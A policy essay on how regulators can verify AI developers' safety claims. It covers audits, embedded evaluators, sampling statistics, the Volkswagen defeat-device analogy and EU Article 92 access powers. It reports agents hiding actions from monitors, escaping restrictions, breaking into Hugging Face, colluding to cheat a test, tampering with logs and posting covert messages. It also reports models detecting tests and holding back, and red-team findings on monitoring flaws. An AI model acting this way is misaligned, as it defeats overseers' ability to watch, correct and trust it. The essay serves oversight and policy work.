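The regulator could instead demand verification of the conclusion that the model gives a beginner little help. That would require a method for establishing what a model cannot do, and researchers do not have one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could prove to each other that they had tested the right model securely. They warn that even if countries could prove this, many important properties may remain impossible to verify because the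 science of evaluation is still young.

Regulators can still reduce the risk by treating successes and failures differently. Solving a task without cheating shows that the model can do it, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, a bad prompt, or the model holding back. A score of 14% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the model's ability, and a release limit should be well below the level that would be dangerous.

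Regulators can also get involved before the test. When a company wants to renew a food approval, the EU regulation requires it to tell the authority which studies it intends to run and how. The authority consults outsiders and advises on the design, but isn't bound by that advice when it later assesses the application. An AI regulator with the same power could ask for more attempts, better tools or a round of training before the developer had a result to defend. It could also ask how easily the model recognizes the test, which developers can check by running Li and colleagues' published software on their own evaluations. If the model can nearly always tell that it is being tested, the regulator should give a low score very little weight, regardless of how many people have signed it.

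## Verification by independent auditors and evaluators

An outside evaluator using better prompts and more attempts might count 60 solved tasks in the biology test, even if an honest developer counted 28. Outsiders also have less reason to stop at a convenient result, because they gain nothing from the release. How far a regulator can rely on them depends on what the developer lets them see, what they may publish, and whether the developer can replace them.

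### Did the developer follow its rules, or is the model dangerous?

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its own rules. For the biology test, the auditor would confirm that the developer ran the test its safety framework prescribes, used the right checkpoint, logged every run and applied the 15% limit. The auditor works from documents, logs and interviews, and may never prompt the model. In a model evaluation, an outsider runs the model to find out what it can do, and may ignore the developer's own test.

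A developer can pass a compliance audit even if its model is dangerous, because it wrote the framework and chose the limit used in the audit, and it can fail with a harmless model if, for example, it lost its logs. An evaluator may learn a lot about a model but nothing about whether the company will later apply its own limit. A regulator therefore needs both audits and evaluations, and a company that advertises "independent review" should have to specify which kind it commissioned.

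### Who chooses the auditor, who pays and who gets the report

UK financial regulators have a strong version of this tool. Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator can require a regulated company to provide a report by a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consulting firm, on any matter the regulator could ask about under section 165. The regulator can approve the company's choice of skilled person or, since 2013, appoint one itself. The company pays in both cases. The regulator sets the questions and receives the report. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, the company's contract must also let the skilled person speak directly to the regulator during and after the work, which would make it hard for the company to suppress an unfavourable draft.

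Section 166 also requires anyone who provides services to the firm on the matter to give the skilled person reasonable help. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to companies that rent computing power to developers. No such rule exists, because section 166 covers financial firms.

Illinois gives the developer much more control. From January 2028, large developers must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the main section of the state's Act. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one the following year if it dislikes the findings.

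The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls, reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and explains any material deviation.

That report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer must give them access, but again "with redactions". No clause requires a developer to give officials an unredacted audit report, yet the Act exempts any they hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected them to obtain some.

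The audit could still be broader than its name implies, because the section it covers includes the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, the auditor has to decide whether the developer's safety claims were misleading, which would be hard to do without testing the model. A cautious auditor will probably read the duty more narrowly and check whether the developer had a reasonable process for reviewing its claims.

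Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer chooses the evaluators and includes any reports from them in the Model Report it sends the AI Office. External evaluation is not required if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

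| Scheme | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who gets the full report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 166 | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The firm | The regulator | In force, for financial firms |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | Starts in January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer, which passes results to the AI Office | In force, for companies that sign |

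California has considered regulating AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defense in lawsuits over injuries. That would have been risky, because developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier and still received the legal protection. The more modest AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with a state agency, let the public report their misconduct, and limit their conflicts of interest. Neither bill became law in the 2025 session.

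A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could affect the Illinois audit requirement. A federal law can replace the Illinois Act only if it requires independent audits of developers' catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law with weaker audits would leave the Illinois requirement in place, unless Congress overrode state AI laws altogether.

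The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The "or" means a company could keep the pledge with a compliance audit and never let an outsider test a model. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

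### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the practical experience comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In 2025, OpenAI answered METR's questions about GPT-5 with written assurances. METR has since gained considerably more inside access.

Some of this work still consists of reading documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, drew on five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the risk report, it published both an original and an updated version of its review, with an appendix on the differences. This is good practice because, if an auditor's comments lead a developer to correct a submission, the regulator should be able to see what the developer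 first wrote.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Developers let such agents write code and run experiments inside their companies, and monitoring software checks the agents' activity for signs of harm. The METR researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One caused the software to misclassify some agents' activity, which made the software much less likely to check that activity.

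According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model would have had almost no chance of finding it. The documents might not have revealed it either, since they would presumably have described the monitoring as Anthropic believed it worked. But one person examined only part of one system, so the exercise doesn't show whether Anthropic's monitoring works in general.

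OpenAI hosted a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the laptops OpenAI issued them never left the building. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions.

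OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because a developer's claim to have fixed a problem is a new claim that someone has to check. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The researchers had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently.

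### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view of what the agents had done, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

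*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had developed a universal way to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. They then spent days jointly researching how to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering also matters for authentication, because a developer's records need protection from its models as well as its employees.

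The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could therefore read what the agents had written but could not rerun the situation with one detail changed, which is the obvious way to test an explanation of a model's behavior. The transcripts they received were limited, so they asked for a fuller set.

The board also held far too much for the investigators to read. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, so three people working all six days and reading nothing else would each have had to read almost 3,900 per day. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

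OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the investigation focused on those days. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the scope of a crash investigation. The magazine argued for a regulator with the power to compel evidence. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US lawmaker asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and how it had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

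These objections concern the terms of the investigation more than its findings. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is informative and easy to provide, and any regulator could require one. But it covers only what OpenAI removed from the published text, not evidence that the investigators never received.

METR has asked for better terms in future investigations, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

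### The case for putting evaluators inside the company

"Embedded assessment" is Charnock and colleagues' term for giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

The main argument for on-site evaluation is that some risks depend on how a company works and not just on its model. Whether an agent can do damage depends on its permissions, on what the monitoring software covers, and on whether anyone reads the alerts. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date. An on-site evaluator can also ask an engineer a question the same afternoon it comes up, and compare the company's account with what its staff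 actually do.

On-site evaluation also gives developers some security. A remote evaluator may need access credentials that travel over the internet, and anyone who stole them could attack the model. An on-site evaluator can use the company's computer in a locked room. Because the contracts and logins already exist, an investigation can start immediately if something goes wrong.

Developers' most obvious worry is that embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects they have no reason to know about, and could then take secrets to a competitor or lose them to a hacker. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting access to what the task requires and imposing a waiting period before an evaluator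 can join a rival. US law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Since a developer's own engineers can often go straight to a competitor, an evaluator bound by a waiting period might pose less risk than they do.

Lawyers will worry that an embedded evaluator's notes could end up as evidence in court. After Capital One suffered a data breach, a federal court ordered it to hand over a consultant's forensic report. If assessments are voluntary, only the companies that accept them run this risk. A legal duty on every large developer to accept them would remove that unfairness.

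The paper suggests reassuring developers with exit clauses that "could even allow developers to withdraw from an evaluation before findings are published". This is a bad idea because a developer could host several evaluations and let only the favorable ones be published, just as it could run a test ten times and report only the lowest result. If a developer won't grant access without an exit clause, the contract should at least let the evaluator announce that the developer used it.

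Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also start to see its problems the way the staff do, which is harder to address in a contract. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside large banks. He criticized the supervisors as too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge they had built up.

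Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for taking unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to government. They also propose that developers explain any refusal of an evaluator's request for information. Regulators should want those refusals in writing, because a list of what an evaluator asked for and did not get would be a good starting point for a formal demand.

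### What has come of the pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

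On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly challenge these without revealing what they cover. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it. The team is also kept separate from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

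These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI in the summer, but they do not extend to everyone. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest one need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The outsiders checking something like the biology test therefore have the least freedom to publish. Some caution is reasonable because their findings could help a criminal, but a right to remove dangerous details would address that risk. A right of approval also allows Anthropic to block findings that are merely embarrassing.

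Financial ties between evaluators and developers raise further doubts about independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's model, Claude, because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help clients adopt it. Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, has a similar problem because Nvidia, which is buying it, has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

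METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it depends less on fees from any one developer, but it still needs a developer's permission for access.

Since the announcement, METR has published two reviews of chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, the second on 5 November. OpenAI's summer pilot became public on 22 October, but it took place before Altman's promise, so it does not fulfill it.

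### What happens when companies stop choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). The state already required many plants to have their pollution audited. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator.

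The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then revisited about a fifth of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the existing system, and the researchers took independent measurements there too for comparison.

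Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the system rather than from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

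Back-checks work because an auditor cannot know which readings will be repeated. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being back-checked, the probability that none of an auditor's n false readings is back-checked is 0.8^n. The chance that at least one is back-checked is therefore 67% for five false readings and 89% for ten.

The old Gujarat system closely resembles the Illinois audit, in which the developer also chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator should also see the similarity between a reading just below a legal limit and a result of 28 solved tasks out of 200. But the experiment's findings apply only partly to AI developers. It tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Random assignment is also easier with hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors than with a dozen developers and a few qualified evaluators,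 because a draw from so small a pool would often select the same evaluator, and the developer would know in advance which one.

The engineers could also measure smoke themselves with standard instruments, but a second AI evaluator has no standard instrument and needs access to the developer's model. Gujarat's auditors mostly wrote down wrong numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to accurately report the result of a weak test. A second team would therefore have to test the model more thoroughly than the first, using its own prompts and more attempts, instead of repeating the same test.

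Central payment looks like the easiest part to copy. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its Act. Lawmakers could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state agency choose the auditors. Developers would then neither choose their auditors nor decide their pay, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

### How deep did the audit go?

"Independently audited" could describe a three-week review of one monitoring system or the work of a permanent team with access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The levels measure how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is. That confidence depends on the auditor's time, access and ability to detect deception.

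At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited period and rely heavily on what the developer gives them. At the second, they have more time and deeper access, and they also examine how the developer makes decisions. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels need techniques that researchers have yet to develop.

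The six-day investigation at OpenAI belongs at the bottom of this scale, however skilled the investigators were. METR's team at Anthropic may reach the second level if its access works as promised. Neither team could rule out deception by a developer determined to lie, because the developer runs the computers that produce the evidence. The Illinois statute sets no level. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but Anthropic acknowledges in its Accenture announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until such standards exist, a regulator could at least require every outside report to begin by stating how many people worked on it, how many days they spent, and which requests the developer refused.

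### Too few people who can do the work

Charnock and colleagues note that relatively few organizations are qualified to carry out embedded assessments, and that an evaluator who takes one on may have to drop other testing or research. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the six-person METR team at Anthropic cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice to draw on.

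Qualified evaluators would be hard to recruit, even though few are needed. If each of the twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 hosted six evaluators, they would need 72 people. But anyone who can find a non-obvious flaw in a developer's monitoring could probably get a well-paid job at a developer. Rules that protect independence shrink the pool further, because specialists give up a lot of money if they are barred from owning shares in AI companies and from joining one for a year afterwards.

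Lawmakers have written rules that allow for the shortage. The Illinois Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which can include experience of hiring or contracting people with expertise in the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The EU Code's exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator is also understandable, but it gives them little reason to help the market for evaluators grow. A stricter rule could require a developer that relies on the exception to pay into a fund for training evaluators, in the amount the evaluation would have cost.

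Auditors will certainly try to use AI to do more with the staff they have, as the investigators at OpenAI did. That makes sense for sorting through 70,000 messages, but METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehavior, and a model that summarizes another model's logs might leave out the same misbehavior. Auditors who use AI this way should read a random sample of the original records themselves and report how often the AI's summary was wrong.

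## When only the developer can run the system

METR's researchers could attack Anthropic's monitoring system only because Anthropic had given them access. A regulator without such access can reread the log of the biology test but can't give the model a new task.

When only the developer can run a system, the regulator may lack the weights, the computing power, the test software or the skill to draw out the model's full ability. The checks the regulator can still do, and the remedy it needs, depend on which of these it lacks.

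### What the regulator might be missing

The weights are the hardest to do without. Outsiders can prompt the released version of a closed model, but they can't access a checkpoint the developer uses only in-house or a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The biology test counts a refusal as a failure, so an outsider who tests the public version may mostly measure how often the model refuses rather than how well it can answer the questions.

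Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose the biology model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, and the regulator allows ten attempts at each of the 200 tasks and 100,000 tokens per attempt. The whole test takes

200 × 10 × 100,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 4 × 10^19 operations

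The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is 250,000 times as many as this test needs. A regulator that had the weights could run the test on a few dozen chips in an afternoon. Even a test a thousand times longer would need less than half a percent of the operations in that threshold.

The test software consists of the tasks, the code that marks the answers and the tools that the model may use. A regulator that has access to the model but not this software has to write its own test, and the scores won't be comparable with the developer's. This shortage is the easiest to fix, because a developer can share the software without sharing the model. Regulators should ask for it with every important result.

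A regulator with all of these could still count only 28 solved tasks if its staff wrote poor prompts. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access is necessary but not sufficient, because developers also choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them. In the biology example, it might show that the developer stopped after one attempt per task, but someone would still have to run the model to find out what a second attempt would add.

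| What the regulator lacks | What it can check from records | What only a fresh run can show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the answers deserve their marks and the marks add up to 28 | How the model handles a new task or a reworded prompt |
| Computing power | How many attempts and tokens the developer used | Whether more or longer attempts would raise the score |
| Test software | Whether saved answers are right, by marking them by hand | Whether the tools worked and the tasks were solvable |
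| Skill | Which prompts and tools the developer tried | Whether better ones would bring out more ability |

### How far the records go

Even without the model, a regulator can add up the marks. If it has the marking code, it can also run that code on the saved answers, which would expose the grading bug that hid a dozen correct answers. It can also look for contradictions to ask about, such as a 100,000-token transcript that the server supposedly produced in ten seconds, or a test whose token count doesn't match the computing bill.

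Reading transcripts takes longer, so a regulator would usually read a random sample. If a share f of the transcripts is forged and the reader recognizes every forgery, a sample of n contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the transcripts are forged and the reader samples 60, the chance of drawing at least one forgery is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The formula assumes a very large collection. If the developer supplied only 200 transcripts and ten were forged, the chance would rise to about 97%, because each genuine transcript the reader sets aside raises the share of forgeries among the rest.

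Readers won't recognize every forgery, however, especially if a language model wrote the fakes. If they spot only half of those they read, the 95% chance falls to 78%. Sampling is also nearly useless for finding rare events. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. A random sample of 60 runs would have had about a one in 800 chance of including any of the three. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 88,000 runs. A regulator looking for rare events therefore needs the complete set of records and software that searches all of them.

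### Running the test again

Suppose the regulator obtains access, gives the model the same 200 tasks and counts 50 solved, or 25%, where the developer had counted 28, or 14%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.039

The gap of 11 percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors. If the model's real success rate had been the same both times, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons. The formula also includes variation between sets of tasks, but both runs used the same tasks, so a gap this large would arise by chance even less often.

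That still doesn't mean the developer lied. The regulator may have written better prompts, or the developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint. To tell these explanations apart, the regulator should first repeat the test exactly as the developer described it, and only then try to improve on it. A large gap between the exact repeat and the developer's reported result casts doubt on the record. If the gap appears only after the regulator changes the prompts, the developer probably elicited too little of the model's capability.

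A single re-run would miss a smaller but equally important falsification. If the model had solved 34 tasks and someone changed the log to 28, an honest re-run would give about 34, which is only 0.8 standard errors from the false figure. It would be more useful to repeat the test ten times and check whether the model exceeds the developer's release limit of 15%. If the ten runs averaged 17%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15.4% to 18.6%, entirely above the limit. The regulator couldn't prove from this that anyone had edited the log, but it would know that the developer should not release the model.

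### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Repeating a test doesn't help if the product can detect that it is being tested. US regulators used to measure a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car drove on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software applied the full emissions controls when these matched the official test and reduced them on the road, so the cars would have kept passing however many times a regulator repeated the laboratory test.

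In a study for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

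Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, the company admitted what it had done. The US Environmental Protection Agency then announced that emissions were up to 40 times the limit and that about 482,000 cars in the country were affected. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

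Outsiders could catch Volkswagen because they needed only an instrument and a car, which anyone could get. Testers can do something similar with a released AI model by opening ordinary customer accounts and setting tasks that look like everyday work, but they can't do this with a model that the developer uses only in-house. A model may also behave differently in tests even if the developer writes no cheating software, since models can often distinguish tests from real use by themselves. And an AI model's answers reach the tester through the developer's servers, whereas the engineers in West Virginia took their gas straight from the exhaust pipe.

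### The EU's power to run the model itself

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the regulator, the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model itself to check the developer's compliance if the information gathered through Article 91 requests is insufficient. The AI Office may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

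False paperwork that is complete and consistent may look sufficient, which leaves a gap in the compliance ground. For the most capable models, the Commission can avoid this gap by relying on the risk ground, which doesn't require it to find fault with the documents first. When it requests access, the Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards beforehand, but it doesn't have to.

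Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that let software send prompts to a model and receive its answers) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 goes much further. The Commission can ask for internal access, the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the wording doesn't limit it to that.

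For the biology test, an API would let the Commission give the model new tasks and more attempts. The source code might reveal the standing instructions and filters that shape the answers. With the weights, the Commission could train the model on a correct example to see whether its score jumps. It could also modify the system's state to try to suppress the model's internal signals that it is being tested.

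The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks every biology question would clearly do so, and a contract term that forbids benchmarking probably would too. Slow access can impede an evaluation just as much. The ten-attempt biology test uses 200 million tokens, which would take 46 days over a single connection at 50 tokens a second. The Commission can and should set minimum speeds in its decision, because a developer could otherwise argue that a slow connection was not a material constraint.

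The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Without this power, the developer could read the Commission's tasks and train its next model to do badly on them. But the same logs could show whether a Commission employee had misused the model, or settle a later dispute about what the model answered. The Commission should therefore keep its own complete log, though the regulation doesn't expressly require one.

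Article 2 doesn't mention the developer's test software, although "tools" and "components" are probably broad enough to include it. It also doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" allows the Commission to take a copy or only to use the weights where they are.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is useful because the people with the most experience testing frontier models have usually gained it under agreements with the developers. The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end an appointment on that basis only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally"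 that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

### What regulators have actually been able to test

In May 2026, before these powers took effect, the Commission still relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. It had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills that the company had released only to selected partners, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had no access to the model, and when a journalist asked whether it had requested access, a spokesman avoided the question. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked.

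Among European authorities, only the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The Institute has no legal power to compel developers, so the EU's lack of such a power in May doesn't explain the difference. The Institute probably benefited from its working relationships with developers and from being able to offer them skilled testing they found useful. That arrangement gave it better access than the EU had, but it lasts only as long as the developers want it to.

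The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a successor model, Mythos 5, in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts this three months after selected partners received it. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* counts five months from Anthropic's original announcement in April, and adds that the company had agreed in principle in June. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch.

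ENISA seems to have gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through negotiation rather than through the power to inspect models in Article 92 of the AI Act. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes access that Brussels had been negotiating. Clubic presents the testing as one of the first practical uses of Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties. The threat of Article 92 may have sped up the talks, since Anthropic granted access a month after the power took effect. The Commission hasn't said whether political pressure was decisive.

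By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a formal request for access under Article 92. Even OpenAI and Anthropic had received only requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the AI Office may conduct an evaluation if the answers to its August requests prove insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that formal investigations could worsen relations with the United States, and presumably so could a demand for an American company's weights.

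A demand for an unreleased model would also revive the dispute over whether the Act covers research before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court rejected that view, Article 92 might not apply to unreleased models, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine by other means.

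The AI Office's size is another limit. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Financial Express, citing the Associated Press, reported at the end of July that the EU had added 38 people to the Office, though it is unclear whether the earlier total included some of them. In August, the Commission asked roughly ten companies about safety. Forty people divided among ten companies is four each, fewer than the six METR has at Anthropic alone, and those four also have to read the reports, answer the lawyers and draft the next requests.

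Money for computers is probably less of a constraint. Isambard-AI, the UK's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, and a couple of dozen of them together have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion parameters. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000. But researchers from many institutions share these machines, so they are poor places to keep model weights that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal. The Commission has said it is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely solely on what developers tell it, etailment reported in September. It did not say which models it would test there.

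Some member states want to move faster. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* describes a letter in which Finland and Estonia call for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary wants a team of evaluators who have already passed security checks. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has also proposed putting EU safety teams inside the developers.

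The AI Office is interested in that approach but has not decided how it would work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop for January 2027 on giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and training data, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact their reports. The Office has had the legal power to demand such access for its own evaluations since August, so ideally it would have asked these questions a year earlier.

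### Whose computer runs the test?

A re-run on the developer's servers still relies on the developer. When the Commission sends a task through an API, the developer's software reads the account name, chooses a server and passes the task to whatever weights that server has loaded. If someone had configured the software to send the Commission's account to a weaker model, the result would look like an ordinary low score. The software would be using the account name to recognize a test, as Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel to recognize an emissions test.

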